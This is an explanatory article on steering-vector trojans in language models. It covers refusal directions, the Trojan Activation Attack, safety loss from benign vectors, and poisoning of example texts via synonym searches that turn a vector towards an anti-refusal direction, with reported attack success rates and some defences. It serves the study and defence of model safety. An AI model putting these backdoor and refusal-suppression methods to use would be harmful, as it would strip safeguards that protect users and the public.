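# Steering-vector trojans: backdoors hidden in the activation space of language models

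## Steering vectors and backdoors explained

A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to a language model's internal activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour without retraining it. Different vectors can make a chatbot answer in Spanish, write in lower case or refuse more requests. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when some condition holds. People share steering vectors, and a downloaded vector could carry a backdoor because someone else chose its numbers. Wang and Shu (2024), in *Trojan Activation Attack*, built vectors that made chat models misbehave and called them trojan steering vectors. Later work has studied subtler artefacts, which have their advertised effect and another one as well.

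### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of processing steps called layers, then converts the final list at the last token into probabilities for the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which differ from text to text and exist only while the model is processing one. The weights are the parameters learned in training, and they stay the same for every text. Steering changes the activations without changing the weights.

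Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the usual way to picture their internals comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token has a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from that vector, computes something, and adds the result back in. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Information stays there until a later layer removes it.

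Steering is easy because each layer already adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector that someone adds between two layers reaches the next one in the same form as an ordinary layer's output. The stream also has plenty of room, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues. They also point out that the individual coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, and the matrices that act on it, without changing what the model does. Someone who inspects a downloaded vector can therefore learn little about its purpose from its individual entries.

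### Computing and applying a vector

The usual recipe is the difference in means. Someone collects texts that have a trait and texts that lack it, runs them all through the model, records the activation h at one chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

For a vector that produces Spanish, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, used 20 pairs of prompts. The two members of a pair were identical except that one ended with an instruction to write in Spanish. Whatever the members of a pair have in common mostly cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is roughly the effect of the instruction. To apply the vector, software adds a multiple of it to the activation at the chosen layer:

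h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose two texts with the trait give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two texts without it give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and their difference is v = (3, −1). If a new text gives the activation (0, 2) and α = 2, the software adds (6, −2), and the activation becomes (6, 0).

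Most of the movement in this example is along the first coordinate, where the two groups differ most. But the second coordinate moved too, because the texts with the trait happened to score lower on it. Any average difference between the two sets of texts ends up in v, including differences unrelated to the trait, whether accidental or planted.

Researchers also use ablation, which removes a direction from an activation instead of adding to it. If v̂ is v scaled to length one, ablation computes h − (h · v̂)v̂, the part of h at right angles to v. In the example, it turns both (0, 2) and the steered activation (6, 0) into (0.6, 1.8), because the two differ only by a multiple of v. Papers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite.

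The choice of layer matters. When Wang and Shu plotted activations from Llama-2-7b-chat, refusals and compliant answers were mixed together at layer 7 but formed separate clusters by layer 10. The strength, α, also matters, because too little has no effect and too much ruins the text. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) chose a strength for one model that was 40 times the strength for another, even though the directions had the same length. A value of α therefore means little without the model, the layer and the length of the vector.

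Hobbyists have often used a variant that Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, described in early 2024. They write contrasting prompts such as "act extremely happy" and "act extremely sad", collect the activations, and run principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction along which data vary most. They call the result a control vector. The *cvector-generator* tool in llama.cpp, a popular open-source program, offers both this method and the plain mean.

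### The refusal direction

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues applied the difference in means to harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They argued that a single direction in each model mediates refusal. Adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it makes the model answer harmful ones.

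Aidakhmetov and colleagues subtract in the opposite order to get the anti-refusal direction, which suppresses refusal when added. All steering vectors are in the same space, and a vector for Spanish need not be at right angles to the anti-refusal direction. If it points partly in that direction, adding it to steer the model toward Spanish also suppresses refusal somewhat.

Researchers still routinely use this method. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts such a direction from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and checks it by adding and removing it. The claim that there is only one direction has held up less well.

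In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They wanted the probability of refusal to rise steadily with α, and ablation to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They found many such directions, some of them independent of one another, and whole cones in which every direction works. Ablating their optimised directions also did about 40% less damage to performance on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, than ablating the difference-in-means direction. So the averaged direction seems to include a component unrelated to refusal, much like the second coordinate in the example.

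Because there are multiple refusal directions, a defender who checks a suspicious vector against only one known direction could miss another that works just as well.

Joad and colleagues computed 11 refusal directions from different sorts of prompt, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, and questions with missing information. The directions were far from identical, typically with cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. But when the researchers ablated the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. A single direction is therefore effective for increasing refusal but does not fully account for it.

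Language models also represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting that closes the user's turn. Activations at the earlier token cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the later one cluster by whether the model will refuse it.

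To test whether the difference is causal, they appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The right answer is no. Steering along the harmfulness direction moved the answer towards yes, while steering along the refusal direction left it at no. If harmfulness and refusal were a single signal, both interventions should have moved the answer the same way.

Two papers find the same separation in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions, an angle of about 81 degrees, in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It also compared four models and found refusal tied specifically to harm in only two of them. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and found cosines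 between -0.10 and 0.10 at every layer. A vector that suppresses refusal may therefore leave the model's internal signal of harm largely intact, so a monitor could still detect it.

Ablating refusal directions works less reliably in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, than in older chat models. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) ablated these directions in four open reasoning models. Harmful compliance rose in all four, but scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30% in relative terms. Attack studies have also used models without such reasoning. Aidakhmetov and colleagues, for instance, tested two, the larger of which has 8 billion parameters. It is unclear how well their results carry over to large reasoning models.

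### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor's trigger is the condition that switches it on, such as a secret token, a topic, or a whole class of requests. The payload is the harmful behaviour that follows. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a demonstration plugin that praises a chosen brand (the payload) when a user asks for shopping advice (the trigger). On harmful requests, it strengthens refusal, as advertised.

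Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs on which the payload appears. Studies define success differently. Aidakhmetov and colleagues counted an answer to a harmful prompt as a success if a majority of three AI judges flagged it as a jailbreak, and they told the judges to mark incoherent answers as safe. Yan and colleagues counted an attack as a success if it steered a recommendation. Yan and colleagues' top rate of 97.8% and the 55% that Aidakhmetov and colleagues reached therefore measure different things, and the higher rate is not evidence of a more dangerous attack.

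An ASR also needs a baseline, and the natural one is the ASR of the clean vector, meaning the vector that the same procedure produces without tampering. Clean vectors can also cause harm. Aidakhmetov and colleagues built one to make Gemma-2-2B write in lower case, and it had an ASR of 25%. Anyone who saw only the tampered vector's ASR would have attributed all of the harm to the attack, including the part caused by steering alone.

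Two questions help to sort the cases: does the artefact look normal in ordinary use, and does its harm depend on a condition? For a vector that makes every answer abusive, both answers are no, and its first user will delete it. For a Spanish vector that leans towards the anti-refusal direction, both answers are yes. The steered model answers a request for a recipe in Spanish as expected, but it may also help with a crime where the unsteered model would have refused.

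The software adds the same αv whatever the user asks. The harm is conditional only because a request for a recipe gives the model no reason to refuse, so there is no refusal to suppress. The mechanism can fairly be described as a portable jailbreak, since the attacker holds no secret key and any user can set it off. It is also a backdoor under a definition that accepts a class of requests as a trigger, and the two are hard to tell apart for someone who tests a download on harmless prompts. A plugin can go further and include a gate, which is a rule or small network that decides for each input whether to add a vector, so the condition is built into the artefact itself.

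### Who shares and uses steering vectors

People do share steering vectors, though on a modest scale. Aidakhmetov and colleagues note that llama.cpp, a program people use to run language models on their own computers, can load a downloaded control vector with a single command-line option. The Debian operating system packages the source code of llama.cpp, including the tool for generating control vectors.

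Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosts ready-made vectors for Llama-3, Mistral-Large, Mixtral, Qwen-1.5 and other open models. One collection for creative writing has separate files for qualities such as a story's outlook, and users mix several files at strengths they choose.

Researchers and developers mostly use libraries to steer models. Two Python packages, repeng and steering-vectors, handle every step from example texts to a steered model. Yan and colleagues audited both for security, along with llama.cpp's control vectors and five others: IBM's activation-steering, pyreft, vLLM-Lens, EasySteer and rotalabs-steer. Aidakhmetov and colleagues list Ember, a paid service from the interpretability company Goodfire that lets customers steer Llama models through individual internal features.

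Yan and colleagues describe an active ecosystem with a large number of hosted vectors, while Aidakhmetov and colleagues say vector sharing is still small compared with the sharing of whole models. Both groups have an interest in the threat being large, so the more modest description is probably safer. The tools all accept a vector, or the examples used to make it, from somebody the user has never met.

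An attacker can tamper in five places. They can publish a vector that is harmful in itself, or alter the example texts so that a correct calculation yields a harmful vector. A plugin that applies vectors can contain a gate and a second, undeclared vector. The code that runs the model can also add a vector. Finally, an attacker can write the effect of a vector into the model's weights, which leaves no separate vector file to inspect.

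## What one fixed vector can do

The simplest thing an attacker can publish is a single vector that the software adds to every token of every text. Wang and Shu described the first attack of this kind to be called a trojan. They released it in 2023 as *Backdoor activation attack* and published it a year later as *Trojan Activation Attack*. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) cites it under the earlier title. The attack has no trigger in the strict sense, though both titles suggest one. A fixed vector can still do harm on some inputs and not on others.

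### The Trojan Activation Attack

Wang and Shu imagine an attacker who can download an open model but cannot afford to fine-tune it. The attacker steers the model towards bad behaviour, then offers it to others through a model-sharing site or a web service. Steering leaves users' prompts unchanged, whereas a jailbreak prompt would add text that the attacker would have to hide from them.

The vector comes from comparing the target, a chat model with safety training, with a "teacher" model that lacks it. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the teacher can be the base model Llama-2-7b. Wang and Shu record the activations of both on a set of prompts and average the differences:

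z = mean(a_target − a_teacher)

This is again the difference in means, with safety training as the trait. The order of subtraction makes z point towards the aligned model, so a negative steering strength moves the target towards the teacher.

To choose the layer, they look for the one where the two sets of activations differ most. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which statisticians use to compare two probability distributions:

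D_JS(a₊‖a₋) = ½ D_KL(a₊‖m) + ½ D_KL(a₋‖m), where m = (a₊ + a₋)/2

Here a₊ and a₋ are the target's and the teacher's activations, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. Because each side is compared with the midpoint m, swapping them doesn't change the result. Wang and Shu searched only the middle layers, where they had found steering most effective. They then ran a grid search for a strength that produced the bad behaviour without ruining the text.

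The tests used two prompt formats. With a freeform prompt, the model has to complete a request, while with a choice prompt it has to pick between an aligned answer and a misaligned one. The table gives percentages before and after steering, rounded to whole numbers, for Llama-2-7b-Chat and for Vicuna-7B, another open chat model.

| Model and format | AdvBench: refused | ToxiGen: refused | ToxiGen: toxic |
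|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, freeform | 76 → 48 | 97 → 17 | 3 → 83 |
| Llama-2, choice | 76 → 23 | 91 → 3 | 8 → 93 |
| Vicuna, freeform | 82 → 2 | 63 → 3 | 35 → 94 |
| Vicuna, choice | 96 → 54 | 86 → 78 | 13 → 21 |

On AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests, steering with freeform prompts cut Llama-2's refusal rate from 75.58% to 48.27% and Vicuna's from 81.92% to 1.73%. With choice prompts, the attack worked better on Llama-2 but much worse on Vicuna, so neither format is stronger in general.

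Wang and Shu used 700 sentences from ToxiGen, a dataset of sentences about 13 minority groups. The large rise in toxic answers adds little to the refusal figures, because the classifier evidently labelled almost every answer that was not a refusal as toxic. Refusals and toxic answers together make up at least 96% of the total in every row, including those for the unsteered models.

Wang and Shu also compared their attack with three prompt-based attacks. The best known, GCG, automatically searches for a suffix that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. Llama-2 refused 16% of AdvBench requests under GCG and 48% under steering, while Vicuna refused about 2% under both. These results are probably not directly comparable, though, because the paper reports that Llama-2 refused 99% of requests under PEZ, another of the prompt-based attacks, but only 75.58% with no attack.

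They suspect that steering did worse on Llama-2 because the misaligned examples were so extreme. Such text may be too far from what the chat model normally writes for a shift between the two to work well.

The answers were often poor as well. When asked for code to send spam, a steered model wrote something that Wang and Shu call "evidently suboptimal". Their AdvBench score depends only on whether an answer contains stock refusal phrases, so a useless answer without them counts as a success. The 1.73% for Vicuna therefore means that the model had almost stopped refusing. The paper does not measure how often Vicuna gave usable help with a crime.

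The method also worked on traits other than refusal. On TruthfulQA, it lowered the share of answers that were both true and informative by about 10 percentage points in Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the larger models were no more resistant.

In all these tests the vector stayed on for every input. Wang and Shu write that "arbitrary input prompts" can trigger it, so it needs no trigger. Some of their vectors would be easy to notice. In the bias test, they gave Llama-2 neutral openings about American actors, and the vector lowered the average sentiment of its continuations from 0.689 to 0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1.

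### How a constant shift can act conditionally

Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score s is above 0, and suppose that the score depends linearly on the activation h, so that s = w·h + b for some fixed w and b. Adding a steering vector gives

s′ = w·(h + αv) + b = s + α(w·v)

The added term does not contain h, so the score of every request moves by the same amount.

Suppose a benign request scores −4, a harmful one scores +2, and a vector lowers every score by 3. The benign request ends at −7, so the model still answers it. The harmful request ends at −1, below the refusal threshold of 0, so the model now answers it instead of refusing. This shift changes the outcome only for requests that start between 0 and 3.

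A flagrant request that starts at +5 would end at +2, and the model would still refuse it. If the user also added jailbreak wording that subtracted another 3, the request would end at −1 and the model would answer it, though neither the wording nor the vector would have been enough alone. The model would also now answer a harmless request that it used to refuse by mistake at, say, +1.

Real models behaved roughly like this when Li and Kasneci (2026) tested them in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*. They applied honest steering vectors for three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) to Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. When they asked harmful questions plainly, the vectors raised the attack success rate by only 0.6, 1.4 and 8.0 percentage points, respectively. When they added a template that forbids the usual refusal phrases, the same vectors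 at the same strength raised it by 24.1, 21.4 and 26.5 points.

The vectors hardly changed how often the models refused harmless requests. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, false refusals changed by at most half a point. On XSTest, which has harmless questions that sound dangerous, false refusals again barely changed for the two Qwen models but fell by 2.4 to 5.6 points for Llama. So a user who tried one of these vectors on ordinary tasks would find no sign of the damage, and with Llama might even think the model had improved.

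The condition here is a class of requests rather than a secret password. The term α(w·v) is the same whether or not the prompt contains a password, so a backdoor triggered by one would need a component that takes the prompt as input, such as a gate.

An attacker could approximate a secret trigger by using a fixed vector to weaken refusal just enough for a chosen jailbreak phrase to work. But other phrases with a similar effect would also work, and users who knew nothing about the attack would find one.

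### Safety loss from untampered vectors

Li and Kasneci did not design their vectors to weaken refusal, so their results also show that steering can do this unintentionally. Several groups have now measured this effect. The largest comparison across models and traits is *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes both Li and Kasneci.

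They tested six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They made the vectors from pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differ only in the letter of the answer, averaging the differences in activation at that letter. They steered the models while asking the 100 harmful questions of JailbreakBench, a standard test set, with and without two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a template, the change was typically under 15 points, but a vector for self-awareness raised Qwen2.5-14B's rate from 4% to 42%. Combined with a simple attack, the same vector brought the rate to 80%.

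The name of a trait is a poor guide to how steering towards it affects a model. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models easier to jailbreak, but steering towards hostility to LGBTQ rights or coordination with other AIs made them harder to jailbreak. The hostility vector also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to the angle between each vector and the refusal direction. For each vector, they computed how fast the attack success rate rises with steering strength, then regressed that slope on the cosine of the angle. The cosine accounted for 85 to 91% of the variance in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. The effect was steepest in the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, where each 0.1 decrease in the cosine was associated with a slope about 19 percentage points per unit of strength higher. These figures are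 for the prefix-injection template, which the researchers chose because it showed the effect most clearly.

To test whether the overlap causes the harm, the researchers subtracted from each vector its component along the refusal direction and ran the tests again. The average change in attack success rate, up or down, shrank by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. Most of the effect remained, even though the removed component had predicted it so well. A likely reason is that models have more than one refusal direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and a vector that opposes one tends to oppose others too. Li and colleagues add that later layers may rebuild the removed component.

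Li and Kasneci therefore stopped relying on the known refusal direction and searched each vector directly for its harmful part, a single direction whose removal restores refusal on harmful prompts. They required the corrected vector to steer almost as the original did and not to increase refusals of harmless prompts. The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent, over three traits and seven attack scenarios.

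| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing one learned direction undid nearly all the damage, and the vectors kept 88 to 113% of their intended effect on average. The two Qwen models were safer than without steering, because the search rewards refusal beyond the original level. The result also held for three jailbreak methods that the search had not used.

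Both constraints were necessary. In a test on Llama with the corrigibility vector, dropping both raised false refusals by 50 points, and the model refused almost everything. The harm these vectors cause can therefore be separated from their intended effect, but only with some care. The experiment used only vectors made without malicious intent, so it does not show whether the method would work on one that an attacker had designed to resist it.

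Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered models in random directions. Without steering, the models answered none of the 100 JailbreakBench requests. Adding a random vector raised harmful compliance to 1–13%, depending on the model and prompt. The AI judge marked incoherent answers as safe, so the answers counted as harmful were not just incoherent text. The main comparison used moderate steering strengths. At the strength chosen for Llama-3.1-8B, the model lost less than 1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but still complied in 4.6% of random pairings of a harmful request and a vector.

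They also steered Llama-3.1-8B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into directions with recognisable meanings. Of 1,000 such features, 817 made the model answer at least one harmful request. The most damaging one, whose label was about modal verbs, worked on 35 of the 100 requests. Another damaging feature, which stood for brand identity, jailbroke the model through Goodfire's public steering service at the default settings. Averaged over all requests, the features produced 4.6% compliance, the same as random vectors, so their meaning seems to matter little.

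Korznikov and colleagues disagree with Li and colleagues about the cause. Korznikov and colleagues compared the harmful features with a known refusal direction and found cosines near zero. Most of the disagreement probably comes from the different kinds of vector the two groups used. Li and colleagues built theirs from traits such as sycophancy, which are plausibly related to refusal. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so hardly any of its push is along the refusal direction. But the random vectors were comparable in length to the activations themselves. A modest push against refusal and a large push in almost any direction may both stop a model from refusing, for different reasons.

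The simple score model fits only the first of these cases. If every request had one score and every vector just shifted it, a vector that pushed one request past the threshold would also push past it every request that started closer. Korznikov and colleagues found little of this pattern. A feature that made the model comply with a request in one category of harm was often no better than average at doing so in another. They conclude that screening features on a few harmful prompts would miss many dangerous ones.

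Averaging weak vectors can also produce a strong one. The same researchers averaged a small set of random vectors that had each made a model answer the same test request, then tried the average on the other 99 requests. For Falcon3-7B, compliance rose from 5.7% with ordinary random vectors to 63.4%, but for Qwen2.5-32B it fell, so the method is unreliable. When it works, the attacker only needs to be able to steer the model and read its answers, and doesn't need a collection of harmful text.

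### How a small shift grows during generation

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A response that starts with "I cannot" naturally continues as a refusal, while one that starts with "Here is" naturally continues as an answer. A vector that slightly changes the odds of the first few words can therefore change the rest of the response.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, argue that benign steering causes harm in this way. They acted as a developer who wants a more useful model, and tried two vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. To make the first, they paired harmless instructions with the openings of a refusal and a helpful answer, and steered towards helpfulness. To make the second, they compared requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a data format for software.

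The helpfulness vector cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised its share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. But both vectors also made Gemma less likely to refuse harmful requests. This is unsurprising for the helpfulness vector, which is an anti-refusal direction computed from harmless examples. The JSON vector's effect is more worrying because a file format has no obvious connection with safety.

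Xiong and colleagues located the effect by comparing the steered and unsteered models' probabilities for each successive token. The differences were concentrated in the first few tokens, where steering made the model less likely to begin a refusal. They also report that steering moves the internal representation of a harmful prompt towards those of harmless ones. In their account, the vector shrinks the "safety margin", the distance between a harmful request and the point where the model would answer it, and the rest of the shift towards answering happens during generation.

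An experiment by Li and Kasneci supports the claim about first words. When they searched for the harmful direction in a vector, they measured refusal on only the first four tokens of each reply. Yet the corrected vectors reduced harmful answers when the complete replies were judged. If the damage had arisen later in the replies, a correction based on four tokens should have missed much of it.

The opening of a response does not always predict the rest, though. Using Goodfire's service, Korznikov and colleagues saw Llama begin a response with a refusal and then comply with the request. Wang and Shu had seen a similar mismatch in steered models, which introduced toxic text by describing themselves as helpful assistants. A test that checks only for an opening refusal would count the Llama response as safe.

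Repeated attempts amplify a small shift further. Suppose a model refuses a request 95% of the time and steering lowers this to 80%. Someone who asks once will rarely notice the difference. Over ten independent attempts, however, the chance of getting at least one answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, with the original model and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, with the steered one. Automated jailbreak tools improve on simple repetition by rewriting the prompt after each failure. Xiong and colleagues ran three such tools against their steered models, and in some cases the attack success rate came close to 99%.

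### Why harm does not prove malice

Steering vectors can make a model easier to jailbreak even when nobody has tampered with them, sometimes by as much as deliberate attacks do. If a downloaded vector for a cheerful tone makes a model twice as easy to jailbreak, the publisher may have poisoned it, or the effect may be unintended. The increase of 57 percentage points that Li and colleagues measured with untampered vectors is in the same range as the 55% attack success rate of Aidakhmetov and colleagues' poisoned vectors. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, but no threshold of harm would cleanly separate the untampered vectors from the poisoned ones.

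Tampering is also presumably rare, which makes the inference weaker still. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 shared vectors are malicious, and that 80% of the malicious vectors and 20% of the non-malicious ones fail a safety test. The test flags 8 malicious vectors and 198 non-malicious ones, so a vector that fails has about a 4% chance of being malicious. The user should still reject it, because the harm is the same either way, but accusing the publisher of tampering would probably be wrong.

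Because so many ordinary features weaken refusal, an attacker does not need to tamper with a vector. They can correctly compute a large number of vectors, test them all, and publish the most damaging one under its true label. The vector would have its labeled effect, and anyone who repeated the computation would get the same numbers. The only dishonest step is choosing the vector for the damage it does, and the file contains no trace of that choice.

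Comparing the published vector with the clean one would give better evidence of intent. If the publisher also releases the example texts, a user can recompute the vector, and a clear mismatch is suspicious whether or not the vector is harmful. A match does not rule out an attack, because the attacker may have poisoned the examples.

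## Poisoning the examples behind a vector

An attacker can corrupt a steering vector by altering only the example texts it is computed from. Aidakhmetov and colleagues replaced about 6% of the editable words in small sets of example texts, mostly with near-synonyms. Vectors computed correctly from the altered texts still had their advertised effect, such as making a model write in Spanish, but also pointed partly in the anti-refusal direction.

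### What recomputing the vector can prove

In their scenario, the attacker publishes a bundle that contains the example texts, the vector, a recommended steering strength and a certificate. The certificate lets anyone confirm that the vector follows from the texts, by running them through the model and repeating the subtraction. The user, who is fairly careful, recomputes the vector, reads the texts to see whether they look natural, and tries the vector on some harmless prompts. If nothing seems wrong, they use it at the recommended strength.

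Recomputing a vector from the published texts would expose one that did not come from them. But if someone doctored those texts before computing the vector, the recomputed vector would still match exactly, so this check would not detect the tampering.

Users could detect the change by comparing the vector with the clean one, but they cannot compute the clean one without the original texts. Aidakhmetov and colleagues had these texts because they poisoned a clean dataset themselves. A real attacker would release only the edited version.

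The attacker also recommends the strength, and can pick one at which the vector does a lot of harm while still seeming to work. The researchers chose strengths this way, then ran the clean vector at the same strength for comparison. Their success rates therefore apply to a well-prepared attacker, and a user who chose a different strength might see less harm.

### How synonyms turn a vector

The attacker first needs the anti-refusal direction, r. Aidakhmetov and colleagues estimated it from 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests. They then looked for edited texts that maximise

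cos(ṽ, r) = (ṽ · r) / (‖ṽ‖ ‖r‖)

where ṽ is the vector that the edited texts produce and ‖·‖ is length. The formula does not include the advertised trait. The trait survives because the search may not touch the instruction that defines it, such as the request to answer in Spanish, so the two members of each pair still differ by that instruction.

Other restrictions keep the texts natural. The search may change only a few words in each text, and every replacement must come from a vocabulary that the researchers screened for offensive terms. The replacement must also be close to the original word in the model's embedding space, where words with related meanings tend to be neighbours. Finally, the researchers capped perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model.

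The search is a modified form of GCG, a method that finds jailbreak suffixes automatically. It works on one text at a time, using gradients to estimate which replacements would raise the cosine. It then tries a sample of edited versions and keeps the best one only if it actually raises the cosine. The cosine therefore never falls, but the search may stop well short of the highest possible value.

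Synonyms can affect refusal because changing a word earlier in the prompt slightly shifts the activation at the last token of the formatted prompt. The researchers recorded each activation at that token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster by whether the model is about to refuse. In a clean pair, the effects of the shared words mostly cancel out, but the search edits the two texts separately, so the effects of the edited words no longer cancel.

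Suppose the clean vector has length 4 and is at right angles to r. Suppose also that the edits move every text with the trait by 1 in the direction of r, and every text without it by 1 in the opposite direction. Both averages move by 1, so the difference between them gains 2 along r. The cosine with r rises from 0 to

2 / √(4² + 2²) ≈ 0.45

The number of pairs plays no part in this calculation. A larger dataset would not dilute the effect if the attacker edited the additional pairs as well. Aidakhmetov and colleagues prove a bound with the same property:

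‖ṽ − v‖ ≤ 2Lnρ

Here n is the number of changes allowed per text, ρ is the furthest one replacement can move a word's embedding, and L is a limit on how strongly the activation responds to such a move. Tighter editing rules shrink the bound, but adding more pairs does not change it. The paper gives no estimate of L, so a user cannot tell from the bound how much damage to expect.

The example also shows that an attacker can change the vector as much by altering the texts without the trait as by altering the texts with it, although a user may read those without it less closely. Earlier work on image classifiers used similar vectors, called concept activation vectors, to measure how much a classifier relies on a concept. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) points out that these measurements can depend strongly on the "rather arbitrary choice" of examples that lack the concept, and proposes an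 attack that exploits this.

If an attacker edits the two texts in each pair separately, a user who compares them should find differences other than the instruction. Reading each text by itself would not reveal these differences. Comparing the texts would not expose the edits in datasets whose pairs differ naturally, for example where people wrote the two texts independently.

### What the attack achieved

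Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested the attack on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using four traits for each model: answering in Spanish, answering in French, writing in lower case, and using bold text. Each of the eight vectors came from 20 pairs, or 40 texts, and they ran each search with three random seeds. They measured the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests and trait compliance, the share of answers with the advertised trait, on 100 harmless ones. A program can check whether an answer has the trait. Three AI judges rated the answers to harmful requests and agreed unanimously on 96% of them.

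The search made about 120 word changes per dataset. The clean vectors were almost at right angles to r, with cosines between -0.10 and 0.10, while the poisoned vectors had average cosines of 0.22 to 0.59. Attack success rates were below 11% for seven of the eight clean vectors. Poisoning raised the rates by 19 to 51 percentage points, to between 20% and 55%.

The biggest rise was for the lower-case vector on Llama, from 4% to 55%. That result also varied most, with a standard deviation of 13 points across the three seeds, so its lead over the next two vectors, both at 49%, could easily be chance. The rise over the clean vector is far too large to be chance.

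Trait compliance changed by at most 11 points, and the two largest changes were increases. Gemma's Spanish vector produced Spanish more reliably after the poisoning, so testing it on harmless prompts would have made a user more confident in it.

A larger turn towards r generally went with more harm, but the relation was loose, as four of the vectors show:

| Model and trait | Rise in cosine with r | Rise in ASR (points) |
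|---|---|---|
| Llama, bold text | 0.49 | 44 |
| Llama, lower case | 0.47 | 51 |
| Gemma, bold text | 0.37 | 25 |
| Llama, Spanish | 0.35 | 19 |

The poisoned vectors did more harm mainly because of their direction. When the researchers capped the cosine during the search, almost all of the extra harm disappeared, and subtracting the component along r from a finished vector also removed most of it. Length explains little of the extra harm, because seven of the eight poisoned vectors were between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as their clean counterparts. The eighth, for bold text on Llama, was 1.78 times as long because the clean vector was unusually short.

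In the main tests, the software added the vector only while the model processed the prompt. The researchers also tested two of the vectors at a lower strength, with steering left on throughout the answer. Attack success still rose from 2% to 43% for Spanish on Gemma and from 6% to 40% for lower case on Llama, so the attack does not depend on one way of applying the vector.

It is also cheap, since each search took about ten minutes on one data-centre GPU.

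### Why the advertised trait survives

Turning a vector towards r might seem bound to turn it away from its original purpose. It does, but by less than one would expect. Take the lower-case vector on Llama, whose cosine with r was 0.48 on average after poisoning. Suppose that the poisoned vector is as long as the clean one, and that it consists of only two perpendicular parts, one along r and one along the clean vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, the part along the clean vector has a length of

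√(1 − 0.48²) ≈ 0.88

as a fraction of the whole. The vector has gained a large component against refusal and lost only 12% of its push towards lower case. Even at 0.59, the highest average cosine in the study, 81% of the original push would remain.

This calculation is idealised. The word changes also move the vector in directions unrelated to refusal or the trait, which reduces its component along the original direction to below 0.88. Clean and poisoned vectors also differ somewhat in length. Finally, behaviour does not follow the length of a component exactly. Compliance for this vector rose from 83% to 91%, although a 12% shorter component should, if anything, have lowered it.

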